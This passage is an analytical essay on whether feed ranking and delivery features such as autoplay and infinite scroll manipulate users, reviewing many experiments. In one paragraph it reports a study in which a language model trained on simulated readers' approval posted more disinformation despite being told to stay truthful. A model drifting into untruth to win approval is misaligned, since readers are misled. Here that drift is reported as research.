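After a platform ranks its items, it must choose how to deliver them. It can put ten on a page with a "next" button, keep adding more as the user scrolls, or start a video before she asks for it. A platform could change its ranking without changing its delivery, or the reverse, so the two should be judged separately, even though critics often object to them together and the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok list both.

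### How the features work

Autoplay changes what happens when a viewer does nothing. According to *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), Netflix shows a button for the next episode as the current one ends, and if the viewer does nothing for five seconds, the next episode starts. With autoplay off, it starts only if she presses the button. She can stop or continue either way, but with autoplay she has to act to stop. Short-video apps go further. On the Chinese platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a full-screen video starts as soon as the user opens the app and repeats until she swipes to the next.

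Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. The end of a page, chapter or episode is a stopping cue, a break at which people tend to consider doing something else. During that break, the user may remember a reason to stop, such as having to get up at six, even though the cue itself doesn't give her one.

Pull-to-refresh lets a user drag the feed down and release it to reload it. Only some refreshes bring up anything new, and people tend to keep repeating an action that rewards them unpredictably, which is why critics compare the gesture to pulling the lever of a slot machine. Notifications draw back people who have already left. A user who is told that someone has mentioned her opens the app to read one comment, sees the feed, and may spend twenty minutes there without having decided to.

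In Kleinberg and his coauthors' model of the party guest, features such as autoplay and infinite scroll can make her more likely to take the next chip automatically, even though the chips stay the same. If the host holds the bowl in front of her and this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, she eats on average three chips she doesn't want instead of one.

### The case against each

*A Necessary Evil* (2026) summarizes a review of 43 papers that identified eleven "attention capture damaging patterns", including infinite scroll and autoplay, which exploit psychological weaknesses through deception or seduction. That description assumes the patterns are manipulative, which still needs an argument.

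The argument against the features is that a countdown gives a man no reason to continue watching and leaves him less time to look for one, whereas the title of the tap video gives him a reason to watch. This also makes the features easier than ranking to classify as manipulative under definitions other than Klenk's. Sunstein asks whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity to deliberate, and autoplay works partly by making deliberation unnecessary. Whether a ranked post sufficiently engages that capacity depends on why the user reacts to it.

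Netflix would reply that autoplay is convenient, and some viewers agree. It saves a woman who has already decided to watch three episodes from looking for the remote. An automatic shop door gives nobody a reason to go in either, but it doesn't manipulate people, because it opens for those already walking toward it. Autoplay is like that door for her, but not for her neighbor who planned to watch one episode. Netflix could serve both by letting viewers say in advance how many episodes to play, as the study of Netflix suggests. Klenk proposes comparing the chosen means with the means that a concern for people's reasons would have produced, and that comparison counts against Netflix here.

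Unlike a countdown, the ranking adapts. Netflix's five-second countdown is the same for everyone, so a viewer can learn about it once and allow for it. A ranking model picks different items for each person and learns from each response. If quarrels begin to bore a viewer, it can try rumors. The recommender in *Unintended Consequences* adapted even to a campaign in which celebrities reminded people to go to sleep. Autoplay's effect also depends on what plays next, since few people would sit through a second dull lecture just because it started by itself.

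Some features adapt to the user too. A notification may be about a video that the system picked from someone's viewing history, in which case the ranking also determines what appears on the phone's lock screen.

Users complain about both recommendations and autoplay. For *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), Kai Lukoff and colleagues asked 120 American YouTube users what made them feel most and least in control in the app. People mentioned recommendations 128 times, and in 77 percent of these answers they felt less in control. They mentioned autoplay only 32 times, but 87 percent of those answers were negative. Opinions on notifications were about evenly split, because some people couldn't resist tapping them while others stopped checking the app once they knew it would alert them. The counts don't measure how strongly each feature affected people, and recommendations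 may have come up more often partly because they appear on almost every screen.

Irrelevant recommendations always made people feel less in control, because they had to scroll past them. People were almost evenly divided on relevant recommendations. Some liked them, and others found them too good, including one who wrote "At times there is no escape" about documentaries.

### Choosing features by their effect

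The contrast between a fixed feature and an adaptive ranking becomes weaker once one asks how the feature got there. Suppose a streaming company runs an A/B test on three versions of its player, with these invented results:

| When an episode ends | Minutes watched per visit |
|---|---|
| The player waits for a click | 40 |
| The next episode starts after 15 seconds | 46 |
| The next episode starts after 5 seconds | 52 |

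The company adopts the five-second version because people watched the most with it. Like the ranking, this process selects by effect, but a ranking model picks an item by its predicted effect on one person, while the company picks a feature by its measured average effect across many. Nobody has to ask whether viewers had a reason to watch the extra twelve minutes. The company also can't tell from the average whether everyone watched twelve more minutes or one viewer in five watched an extra hour. A feature chosen this way can exploit a weakness that many people share, though not one particular to a single person, and it affects the people with that shared weakness most.

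Companies test features like autoplay. Google confirmed to Android Authority (2025) that it was running an experiment in which videos started playing when people opened the YouTube app. Some users said this happened even with autoplay turned off. Google said the experiment was meant to help people discover content. In an unconfirmed account reported by Startuppedia, an anonymous poster who claims to have built Netflix's autoplay wrote that the team tried it first on the web player, where testing was easiest, and that new ideas had to pass tests of viewing time and retention.

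The autoplay countdown influences the viewer every time an episode ends, and it is there because it kept earlier viewers watching. One might object that a company can also adopt a chronological feed to keep customers, and that this doesn't make the feed manipulative. But the company doesn't pick the posts in such a feed to keep customers.

### Two mixed feeds

A chronological feed with infinite scroll helps to separate ranking from delivery. The order of the posts manipulates nobody, but on Klenk's view the infinite scroll does if the company kept it because people stayed longer. Newest-first order has a stopping point, the last post the user saw on her previous visit, and infinite scroll carries her past it into posts she has already read. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024) cites an experiment on Twitter in which people felt more in control of their scrolling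 when the interface showed that they had run out of new posts.

The opposite combination is engagement ranking on numbered pages. The driver who needs to hear about the bridge gets ten posts and a "next" button, so she can stop and ask herself whether to go on. But the ten posts include the celebrities' quarrel and not the bridge closure, and stopping at the end of the page won't inform her of it. The ranking might even exploit the page break. If the scoring formula gave points for opening page two, the system would learn to end page one with whatever makes people click "next".

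The ranking largely determines whether the posts show her reasons to read, believe or do something, while the interface affects whether she gets a chance to weigh her reasons for staying. Doing one well doesn't make up for doing the other badly. Well-chosen videos, for example, don't justify removing every stopping point.

### What happens when one feature changes

The Netflix study tests the effect of autoplay almost separately from ranking, because episodes of a series play in a fixed order and series made up 86 percent of participants' viewing time. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 76 American adults who watched Netflix regularly to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. They compared the participants' Netflix records with those of the previous six months. Relative to the group that kept autoplay, people without it watched 21 minutes less a day. Their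 sessions, usually about 56 minutes long, were 17.6 minutes shorter, and they took 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't change significantly.

Daily viewing rose in both groups, probably because the study made people think about Netflix, so the 21 minutes mean that one group's viewing rose by less. The records also include everything that played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the difference may come from episodes that played while they slept.

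Before the study, 95 percent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, although 62 percent disagreed with statements in favor of autoplay. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant noticed how many episodes they were watching only after having to pick up the remote for each one. Netflix has let people turn autoplay off since 2020, but only in a web browser, and 92 percent of the participants typically watched on a smart TV.

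Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, changed two features of TikTok separately. Twenty people aged 21 to 28 logged in to their own accounts in a laboratory, so they saw their usual kind of recommendations. Each used four versions of the feed in varying order. A researcher interrupted them after 4 to 12 minutes and asked how long they thought they had been watching.

| Version of the feed | Sense of agency (higher is better) | Average overestimate of time spent |
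|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" button after a fixed number of videos | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Each video waits for a tap | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Only the two versions without autoplay significantly raised participants' sense of agency. Yet participants preferred the "load more" button, and one said that people open TikTok to let themselves "be carried along". Participants also overestimated how long they had watched, which doesn't fit the idea that such feeds make time seem to pass quickly. With so few participants, the differences between the two features may be due to chance. They may also arise because tapping for every video is more of a nuisance than tapping once in a while.

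Ruiz and his coauthors had thirty students browse the same 30 posts in the same order. Half used infinite scroll, and the other half used an interface that made them choose a reaction or "not interested" before each new post. The second group recognized the posts better afterwards, scoring 2.89 against 1.20 on a measure that corrects for guessing. But they spent about 17 seconds on each post, compared with 7 for the scrolling group, which may explain much of the gain. More than half found the interface frustrating, and only a fifth wanted to see it in more apps.

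In the largest of these experiments, reported in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 teenagers installed an app that instead added a decision point when they opened social media. One group had to wait six seconds each time, and its daily use fell 36 percent from its level in the two weeks before. A second group had to say how long it meant to stay, and its use fell 31 percent. Every group had some intervention, but a third group, which the app asked about its reasons only every fifth time, barely changed its use. Teenagers who had to wait opened social media 59 percent less often, though their visits became 40 percent longer. Their satisfaction with social media didn't fall.

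A six-second wait before TikTok opens presumably works by giving people time to notice the reasons they already have, since it offers no argument against opening the app. If the wait helps them act on those reasons, it reveals reasons in Klenk's sense, and a design that removes the delay can do the opposite.

What people want from such changes also depends on why they opened the app. Lukoff's earlier study included design sessions with 13 YouTube users, who wanted more control when they had something specific in mind, such as a recipe, and were happy to let the app choose videos when they wanted to relax. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) built on this with an app for watching YouTube. In a three-week trial, 46 Americans who wanted to change their YouTube habits spent a week each with a version that opened on recommendations, one that opened on a search box, and one that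 let them switch between the two. Being able to switch gave them a greater sense of agency, more satisfaction and a better match with their goals. In an earlier survey of 606 users, about a third of people's goals were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things. Stopping points can help people watch less, but watching different things depends more on what the platform recommends.

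### Varying both at once

None of these experiments changed the ranking and the interface separately. SwitchTube moved the recommendations without changing how YouTube chose them. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) tested hiding Facebook's whole newsfeed, which removes both the ranking and the scroll. Other research has changed only which items users see. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that paid some users to turn personalization off for four weeks. These users used the app less afterwards than a control group did and reported working or studying more efficiently. *WatchLens* (2026) presents a platform for such tests that can vary the recommendations beside a video while keeping the interface the same.

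Ranking and interface may strengthen each other. In *Slide or Feed*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare two layouts in a theoretical model. A "feed" shows several items at once and the viewer picks one, while a "slide" plays one item at a time, so the algorithm in effect chooses. When recommendations are poor, viewers do better picking for themselves. As recommendations improve, the slide becomes more profitable, because people keep watching without the effort of choosing. Kuaishou moved from the feed toward the slide.

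When the tap video appears in a list, the man reads its accurate title and clicks because of the information in it. In a slide, the video is already playing before he has weighed anything, and he decides only whether to leave. The defense that a system trained on viewing time will learn to favor informative titles therefore works only where people see the titles before they watch.

An experiment testing both ranking and infinite scroll would need at least four groups, combining chronological or engagement ranking with numbered pages or infinite scroll. Suppose people spent 20 minutes a day on a chronological feed with numbered pages, 25 if the platform changed only the ranking, 25 if it changed only the scroll, and 45 if it changed both. Removing either feature from the full version would then cut use by 20 minutes, although the two together had added only 25. A company could truthfully say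 that either one adds just five minutes by itself.

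## When a feed amplifies someone else's post, who manipulates?

Most recommender systems choose among posts and videos that other people made, so a company accused of manipulating its users can blame the people who posted them. Klenk raised this problem in a 2021 footnote about Twitter and left open whether the algorithm manipulates "in addition to, or instead of," the people who post. Either can be true, depending on the post.

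When a feed shows a woman's post to a stranger, she influences him by what she wrote, and the feed influences him by showing him that post instead of something else. Her reasons for writing it may have nothing to do with why the system picked it, so one influence can be manipulative when the other isn't.

### Four posts

The verdicts below follow Klenk's definition.

| What happens | Creator | Ranking system | Company |
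|---|---|---|---|
| A woman whose mother waited eleven hours in an emergency room writes an angry account of it. The feed shows it to a man because he tends to reply to such posts in a rage. | Tells readers what happened and why it angers her. Not manipulative. | Picks the post for his likely reply. Manipulative. | Decided how much a reply is worth |
| A page posts "Only people who don't love their mothers will scroll past this." A chronological feed shows it because it is new. | Uses guilt to get shares. Manipulative. | Sorts by time. Not manipulative. | Supplies the channel and decides whether to allow such posts |
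| An engagement-ranked feed puts the same post first because people share it. | Manipulative, as before | Picks the post for the effect the page wanted. Manipulative. | Decided how much a share is worth |
| A baker who writes about bread notices that complaints about customers bring him more readers, and starts to complain every week. | Manipulative insofar as he picks complaints because they work | Gives complaints more readers. Manipulative toward those readers. | Decided which reactions bring a post more readers |

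The emergency-room post is the most disputed. The man may have good reason to be angry after reading it. If so, Pepp and her coauthors probably wouldn't call the feed's choice manipulation, because it hasn't bypassed his judgment. Alexander Fischer would agree, but for a different reason. In *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media* (2022), he defines manipulation as intentionally making an end seem more pleasant or unpleasant to someone. The manipulators are then people with an agenda who use social networks to pursue it, although Fischer grants that the algorithms help by favoring posts that make people angry. On this view, nobody manipulates the man, and only the page manipulates the people who share the post about mothers.

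Fischer's view makes it easier to say who is to blame, but it implies that no manipulation would occur if a company enraged millions of people using only honest posts.

### Marianne

Klenk's footnote belongs to an example about Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favors posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side. She knows that the more radical people she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away from Twitter resenting the media and the Left more than before. Like Zaire with the baby-product advertisements, she recognizes the influence, but she still seems manipulated to Klenk.

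This verdict about the radicals would stand even if Marianne were wrong about the algorithm. With a chronological feed, she would be like someone who sees the post about mothers because it is new. If she is right about the algorithm, the feed manipulates her too.

Suppose Marianne follows 100 accounts, ten of them radical. Each account posts once a day, and she reads 20 posts. A chronological feed would show her two radical posts a day on average, while a feed that ranks by predicted reactions might show her all ten. She would not have seen the eight extra posts if the radicals hadn't written them or if the feed hadn't ranked them so high, so responsibility for those posts doesn't have to be split in half.

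Marianne is arguably responsible too, since she could unfollow the radicals. But she may have good reason to know what they are saying, and by following ten such accounts out of 100, she isn't asking for half of her feed to come from them.

### Sincere authors, misleading feed

A feed can also mislead people when everyone posting is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people in a town post about the closure of its main bridge. 950 write that it is a nuisance but the bridge needs repairs, and 50 are furious with the council. A reader is three times as likely to comment on a furious post. If the feed ranks by predicted comments and shows her 20 posts, all 20 may be furious, whereas a random selection would contain one on average. She concludes that most of the town is furious with the council and adds an angry comment herself.

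Every author meant what they wrote, and nobody at the company wanted her to misjudge the town. Still, the feed picked the posts to get a reaction rather than to show her reasons, so it meets Klenk's definition. It may also meet Noggle's newer definition, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, if her mistake about the town is part of why she comments. Her belief is a side effect of the ranking, but it helps get a reaction from her.

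Klenk writes of unwitting and emergent manipulation, which can occur without anyone intending it. The term "emergent manipulation" comes from *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy* by Pham, Rubel and Castro, who use it more narrowly. They apply Klenk's definition to groups, and call a group's manipulation emergent if it can't be reduced to the manipulation of individuals and doesn't depend on which individuals respond.

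Pham and colleagues' main example is the "Do So!" campaign before the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica amplified a real protest movement that encouraged young people not to vote, expecting this to keep more Afro-Caribbean than Indo-Caribbean voters at home. The firm's former chief executive boasted that it swung the election by about 6 percent, though Pham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how well such campaigns work. The young people who passed the message on may have been sincere, but Cambridge Analytica had a plan. In the bridge example nobody has a plan, and the closest thing to one is the scoring formula, which the company wrote for a different purpose.

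### What creators learn from the feed

So far, only the selection of posts has varied. But authors see which of their posts do well and may write more of the same kind, as the baker does.

Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 is the best-known example. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would promote interaction between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that Facebook measured the change's success with points: one for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post listed things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew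 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

Political parties complained too. In April 2019, Facebook's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team said its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". This is a clear example of what Klenk describes, someone choosing means by their effect.

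Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for attacks they would have made anyway. According to an analysis by Dominik Batorski, whose firm studies social media, the Polish party Civic Platform had already turned more negative on its official pages in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive on its own after 2018 (*Washington Post*, reprinted in Stars and Stripes, 2021). But much of the parties' fighting takes place on unofficial pages, which Batorski didn't count. He also found that negative posts seemed to spread more after 2018, so the rewards may have changed even if not every party responded to them.

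The evidence about individuals is better. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users whose outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. The effect is small, though it could add up over time. It was weaker for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what gets likes and shares.

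The team also ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated Twitter. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and the researchers paid them for collecting likes. When outrage earned more likes, people increasingly chose it. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for half of the participants, who learned to post those instead. So a feed could presumably teach people to be calmer too. Because participants were paid to seek likes, the experiments show that people can learn what gets likes, but not how much they care about likes outside the laboratory.

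The likes in these studies come from other people, not from the ranking. But Brady and colleagues point out that the ranking determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it. They add that platforms can amplify outrage this way without meaning to, because outrage draws engagement.

Learning of this kind makes it harder to say whether a creator is sincere. Someone who gets more likes for angry posts may gradually write angrier ones without noticing, and still mean every word. On Klenk's earlier definition, she isn't manipulating anyone as long as she intends to give her readers reasons. On the functional version, whether she manipulates depends on what explains her choice of means, and the explanation may differ for different parts of a post. She may have chosen the topic because she thinks it matters and the tone because it has brought her likes.

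More recent studies disagree about what politicians learn. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (Formentin, 2025) studied more than 1.5 million tweets that members of parliament in Britain, Spain and Greece posted in 2021. It found that engagement with positive and negative messages influenced the tone of later ones. Opposition members responded more to engagement with negative messages, and government members to engagement with positive ones. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) looked at politicians' exchanges with the other party and also found that politicians adapt to their audience. But engagement didn't reinforce anger or toxicity, and seemed to favor explanation and discussion of issues.

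The rewards for rudeness are also limited. According to *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026), the predicted reward for a post on X rises with its toxicity only up to a fairly mild level and then falls. The most rewarded 1 percent of posts had a median toxicity of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all posts. A politician who learns from these rewards would become a little more hostile but not abusive.

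Creators may also adapt to a ranking they only imagine. In *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed creators who pin hostile comments where everyone will see them, partly in the hope that the algorithm rewards controversy, even though they expect doing so to hurt them emotionally. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which creators kept inappropriate comments on their posts for similar reasons. Readers see the hostile comments whether or not the algorithm works this way, so a company that doesn't explain its ranking contributes to how creators act on their guesses. Publishing the weights may not help either, since creators on X can now read that a reply is worth ten likes.

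In a simulation in *CHASE* (2026), one language model ranked documents, another rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Over 20 rounds, a document's rank became a worse guide to its quality, even though the ranking model never changed. The size and form of the effect varied a good deal between subjects.

Companies may want creators to respond to ranking. Facebook hoped that its 2018 change would get people to post more, so it was trying to influence them as authors as well as readers. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows some viewers videos that aren't worth their time, because the attention encourages creators to make better ones, which other viewers enjoy. This can benefit viewers overall, but the platform shows the first group those videos for a reason unrelated to their own reasons to watch.

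### When the company makes the videos too

With AI-generated videos, one company can supply both the content and the ranking. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a video model and an app for making videos with it. OpenAI has since closed the app because it used too much computing power, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026). Dorn's *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (2025) describes Meta's feed of AI-generated videos, Vibes, as one where nearly everyone involved is a bot.

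A person who thinks of a video and types a request for software to make it is still a creator who may have something to say. If the company's software also generated the ideas and kept whatever people watched longest, the company would have no creator to share responsibility with. Software trained on people's reactions can also produce a post more provocative than any that somebody has written, while an ordinary feed can only pick from existing posts.

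In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write pairs of posts about news articles, and 20 simulated readers picked the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers then trained each model on the winning posts and the readers' comments. The trained Qwen beat the original in about 57.5 percent of comparisons, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, even though it was instructed to stay truthful. The trained Llama won 52.4 percent of its comparisons, and its disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Training on approval can therefore make a model less truthful but doesn't have to. The simulated readers may differ from real ones, and the only check with human judges covered sales pitches.

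### "We only pass on what people say"

Platforms can reply that they only pass on what users chose to post to people who chose to follow those users. Facebook has made related arguments. Zuckerberg called the idea that it deliberately pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want to appear next to such content. A Facebook vice president told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization.

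Zuckerberg's argument responds to a charge about intentions, but Klenk's functional version of the charge doesn't depend on them. Comparing a feed to a radio phone-in tests the rest of the defense. The callers choose to call and mean what they say, and the listeners choose to tune in. If the producer puts through only the ten angriest of 200 callers, she is doing more than passing on what people say. If she does this every week, people who want to get on the air will learn to sound angry. The defense works for a chronological feed, which resembles a phone-in that takes calls in the order they arrive, but not for a feed that picks posts by predicted reactions, regardless of legal liability for amplifying other people's posts.

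The claim that people chose to follow the authors is often false as well. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Facebook also ranked a post higher if people further down the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it, so a user could see a post partly because of how strangers were likely to react to it. On TikTok, a new user has hardly had time to follow anyone. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin 2026) reports that the video-editing company Kapwing studied 10,742 videos and found that 59 percent of what TikTok showed new accounts was AI-generated junk. Even when people did choose whom to follow, that doesn't determine which of those accounts' posts they see, as Marianne's case shows. An audit of Twitter found that its ranking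 showed people angrier tweets than a newest-first list from the accounts they followed.

The defense is right that users bring their own tastes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large field experiment that changed the algorithm for some users of the platform TipTop. Those users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts but became 18 percent more likely to share the ones they did see, so their toxic sharing fell by only about 14 percent. People who wanted to share such posts partly made up for seeing fewer of them. Users with the ordinary algorithm saw 19 toxic posts a month, about five of them because of the algorithm.

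## Must a feed be shown to change people before it can be called manipulative?

A company accused of manipulating its users can point to large experiments in which altering the feed did not change people's political opinions. The strength of this reply depends on what the critic claims. In the earlier invented example, the stranger's provocation had a 6 percent chance of drawing a comment. If a feed shows it to 100 such users, about 94 won't comment. One can ask whether the feed's influence on all 100 was manipulative, or whether it produced manipulated behavior in the six or so who commented.

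### Failed attempts

On the indifference view, the influence on all 100 was manipulative, because the feed chose the post for each of them in the same way. Klenk wrote in 2020 that there can be "very bad manipulators", who try to steer people without regard to their reasons and fail. A man who sends out a thousand sob stories to get money is no less manipulative if nobody pays. Klenk therefore wanted researchers to study the "supply side", meaning the aims of software and the companies that build it, and not only the effects on users.

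Other philosophers require something of the influence itself. On Barnhill's definition, a person has to fall short of some ideal for belief, desire or emotion, so a user who glances at the provocation and calmly scrolls on has not been manipulated. Allen Wood, whom Klenk cites for the close link between manipulation and autonomy, would presumably ask whether the post interfered with how she makes her own choices. Pepp and her coauthors require that the influence tend to bypass people's rational decision-making, and that this tendency help explain why the influence occurs. The provocation could meet their condition even if it doesn't affect most people, but someone would have to show that it bypasses people's judgment often enough to count as a tendency.

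These three views therefore need evidence of what a user noticed and felt when she saw the post, and of whether she would have reacted the same way after a moment's thought. They don't need evidence of lasting change, because the feed could have manipulated her even if it left her opinions unchanged.

### Behavior that an injustice explains

Manipulated behavior needs its own account. In the chapter that compares manipulation with bullshit, Klenk proposed that behavior (including beliefs and feelings) is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

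Klenk's main example is Othello. Iago tricks him into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Iago wronged Othello by deceiving him, and this wrong explains the belief, the rage and the killing. The belief could be manipulated even if it were true, because Othello could still complain about how he came to hold it. If he had got the idea from a bad dream, his belief would be tragic but not manipulated, because no injustice would explain it.

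The words "in the right way" exclude cases like one Klenk takes from the philosopher David Enoch. A kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar with almost nothing in it but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and comes to love it. The kidnapping led to her passion, but she could have acquired it in similar circumstances without any injustice, for instance if snow had trapped her in a friend's cabin. Klenk admits that a full account of the right kind of explanation is still missing.

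People can be manipulated without anyone intending it, since injustices can occur unintentionally. Klenk applies this to recommender systems that make people more likely to believe falsehoods. If people are entitled to the truth, which Klenk only supposes, such a system helps to violate that entitlement. Someone it leads to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged would then be manipulated, whether or not software can have intentions.

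The account seems too broad. A woman who hands her wallet to an armed robber does so because of an injustice, but he has coerced her, and elsewhere in the chapter Klenk treats coercion as a different kind of influence. Klenk also accepts that underpasses built too low manipulate the people they keep from reaching a public beach, though it is more natural to say that the underpasses exclude them. Defining manipulated behavior more simply, as behavior brought about by manipulative influence, avoids both results. Klenk's question of whether the person would have done the same without the wrong is still a good test of this.

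In the invented example, two of the 100 users would have commented even on reflection, which leaves about four comments as candidates for manipulated behavior. To show that those four were manipulated, a critic would need to establish that the feed caused them and that the way it did so was wrong. The second part depends on what users are entitled to. Klenk says that a chess player who feints on one side of the board doesn't manipulate his opponent, because no rule of chess requires him to help her see her reasons. Users of an app full of funny dog videos may likewise not be entitled to such help.

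Experiments can help with the first part. By comparing people who see one feed with similar people who see another, they can show that a feed made a difference. Experiments alone can't show that manipulation caused the difference, since a user may have changed her mind because she read a good argument.

### The field experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of them chronological feeds and followed them for three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced by about a third what 23,377 Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics. In a third experiment, researchers removed reshared posts.

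Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. In summer 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and the researchers paid people to stay on one or the other for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 active American users who finished, about three quarters had used the algorithmic feed before. Random assignment therefore switched the algorithm off for some people who were used to it and on for some who weren't.

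*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X's algorithmic feed with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in summer 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of them counted as polarizing. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts far down the feed for one group and adding more of them for another. Two control groups kept X's order.

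*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which ran on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension gave 9,386 Americans either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives, such as favoring constructive posts or inserting news from reliable sources.

Several of these studies measured affective polarization, meaning how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Participants rated the parties or their supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Where the table gives differences in standard deviations, 0.2 would be small.

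| What the researchers changed | Engagement | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm switched off (Guess and colleagues) | Time spent fell substantially | No significant change |
| X, algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | +0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policies and current events; no change in affective polarization |
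| X, algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | −0.06 standard deviations, not significant | No significant change |
| X, fewer polarizing posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| X, more polarizing posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | No significant change | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Three platforms, five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Per day, 22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit, 19 seconds more on X | Gap between feelings toward the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

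### Time, emotion, beliefs and well-being

These results concern different things, and a feed can affect one without affecting another.

An engagement-optimized feed's influence succeeds if it increases engagement, because that is its aim. By that measure, the algorithms mostly succeeded. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without them, and X's algorithm raised engagement among people who had been using the chronological feed. But four of the five alternatives in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge appeared to increase the time people spent on X, which suggests that the company's ranking wasn't the best even for that purpose. In the Italian simulation by Pisani and colleagues, a chronological feed lowered engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user but raised it in about a third of the months. More time on a platform doesn't show that anyone's judgment failed, since a feed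 that was better at finding posts people had reason to read would also keep them longer.

**Emotion.** Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys in the feed itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer polarizing posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness than their controls, and those who saw more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. After the experiment, the researchers asked participants about their emotions over the past week and found no significant differences. The brief effects in the feed are more relevant to Barnhill's definition than later opinions are, because they occur at the moment of influence. But the scores don't show whether the anger was out of place, since a reader may have good reason to be angry at a post that defends political violence.

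The experiment is also weaker evidence about engagement ranking than about a type of post, because the researchers moved posts within X's feed without changing what X optimizes. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

**Beliefs.** When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, 25.2 percent of participants considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky were also more common, at 40.9 against 33.4 percent. The researchers found that the algorithm showed 20 percent more conservative posts and less than half as many posts from news organizations, which may explain these differences. Such opinions may move faster than party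 loyalty. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts.

Affective polarization can move, though, if researchers design the ranking to affect it. The 1.5-degree change in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge equals about two and a half years of the average increase in the United States, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year. It is still small on a 100-point scale, and the effect on the wider polarization index was only 0.027 standard deviations. Participants became warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own.

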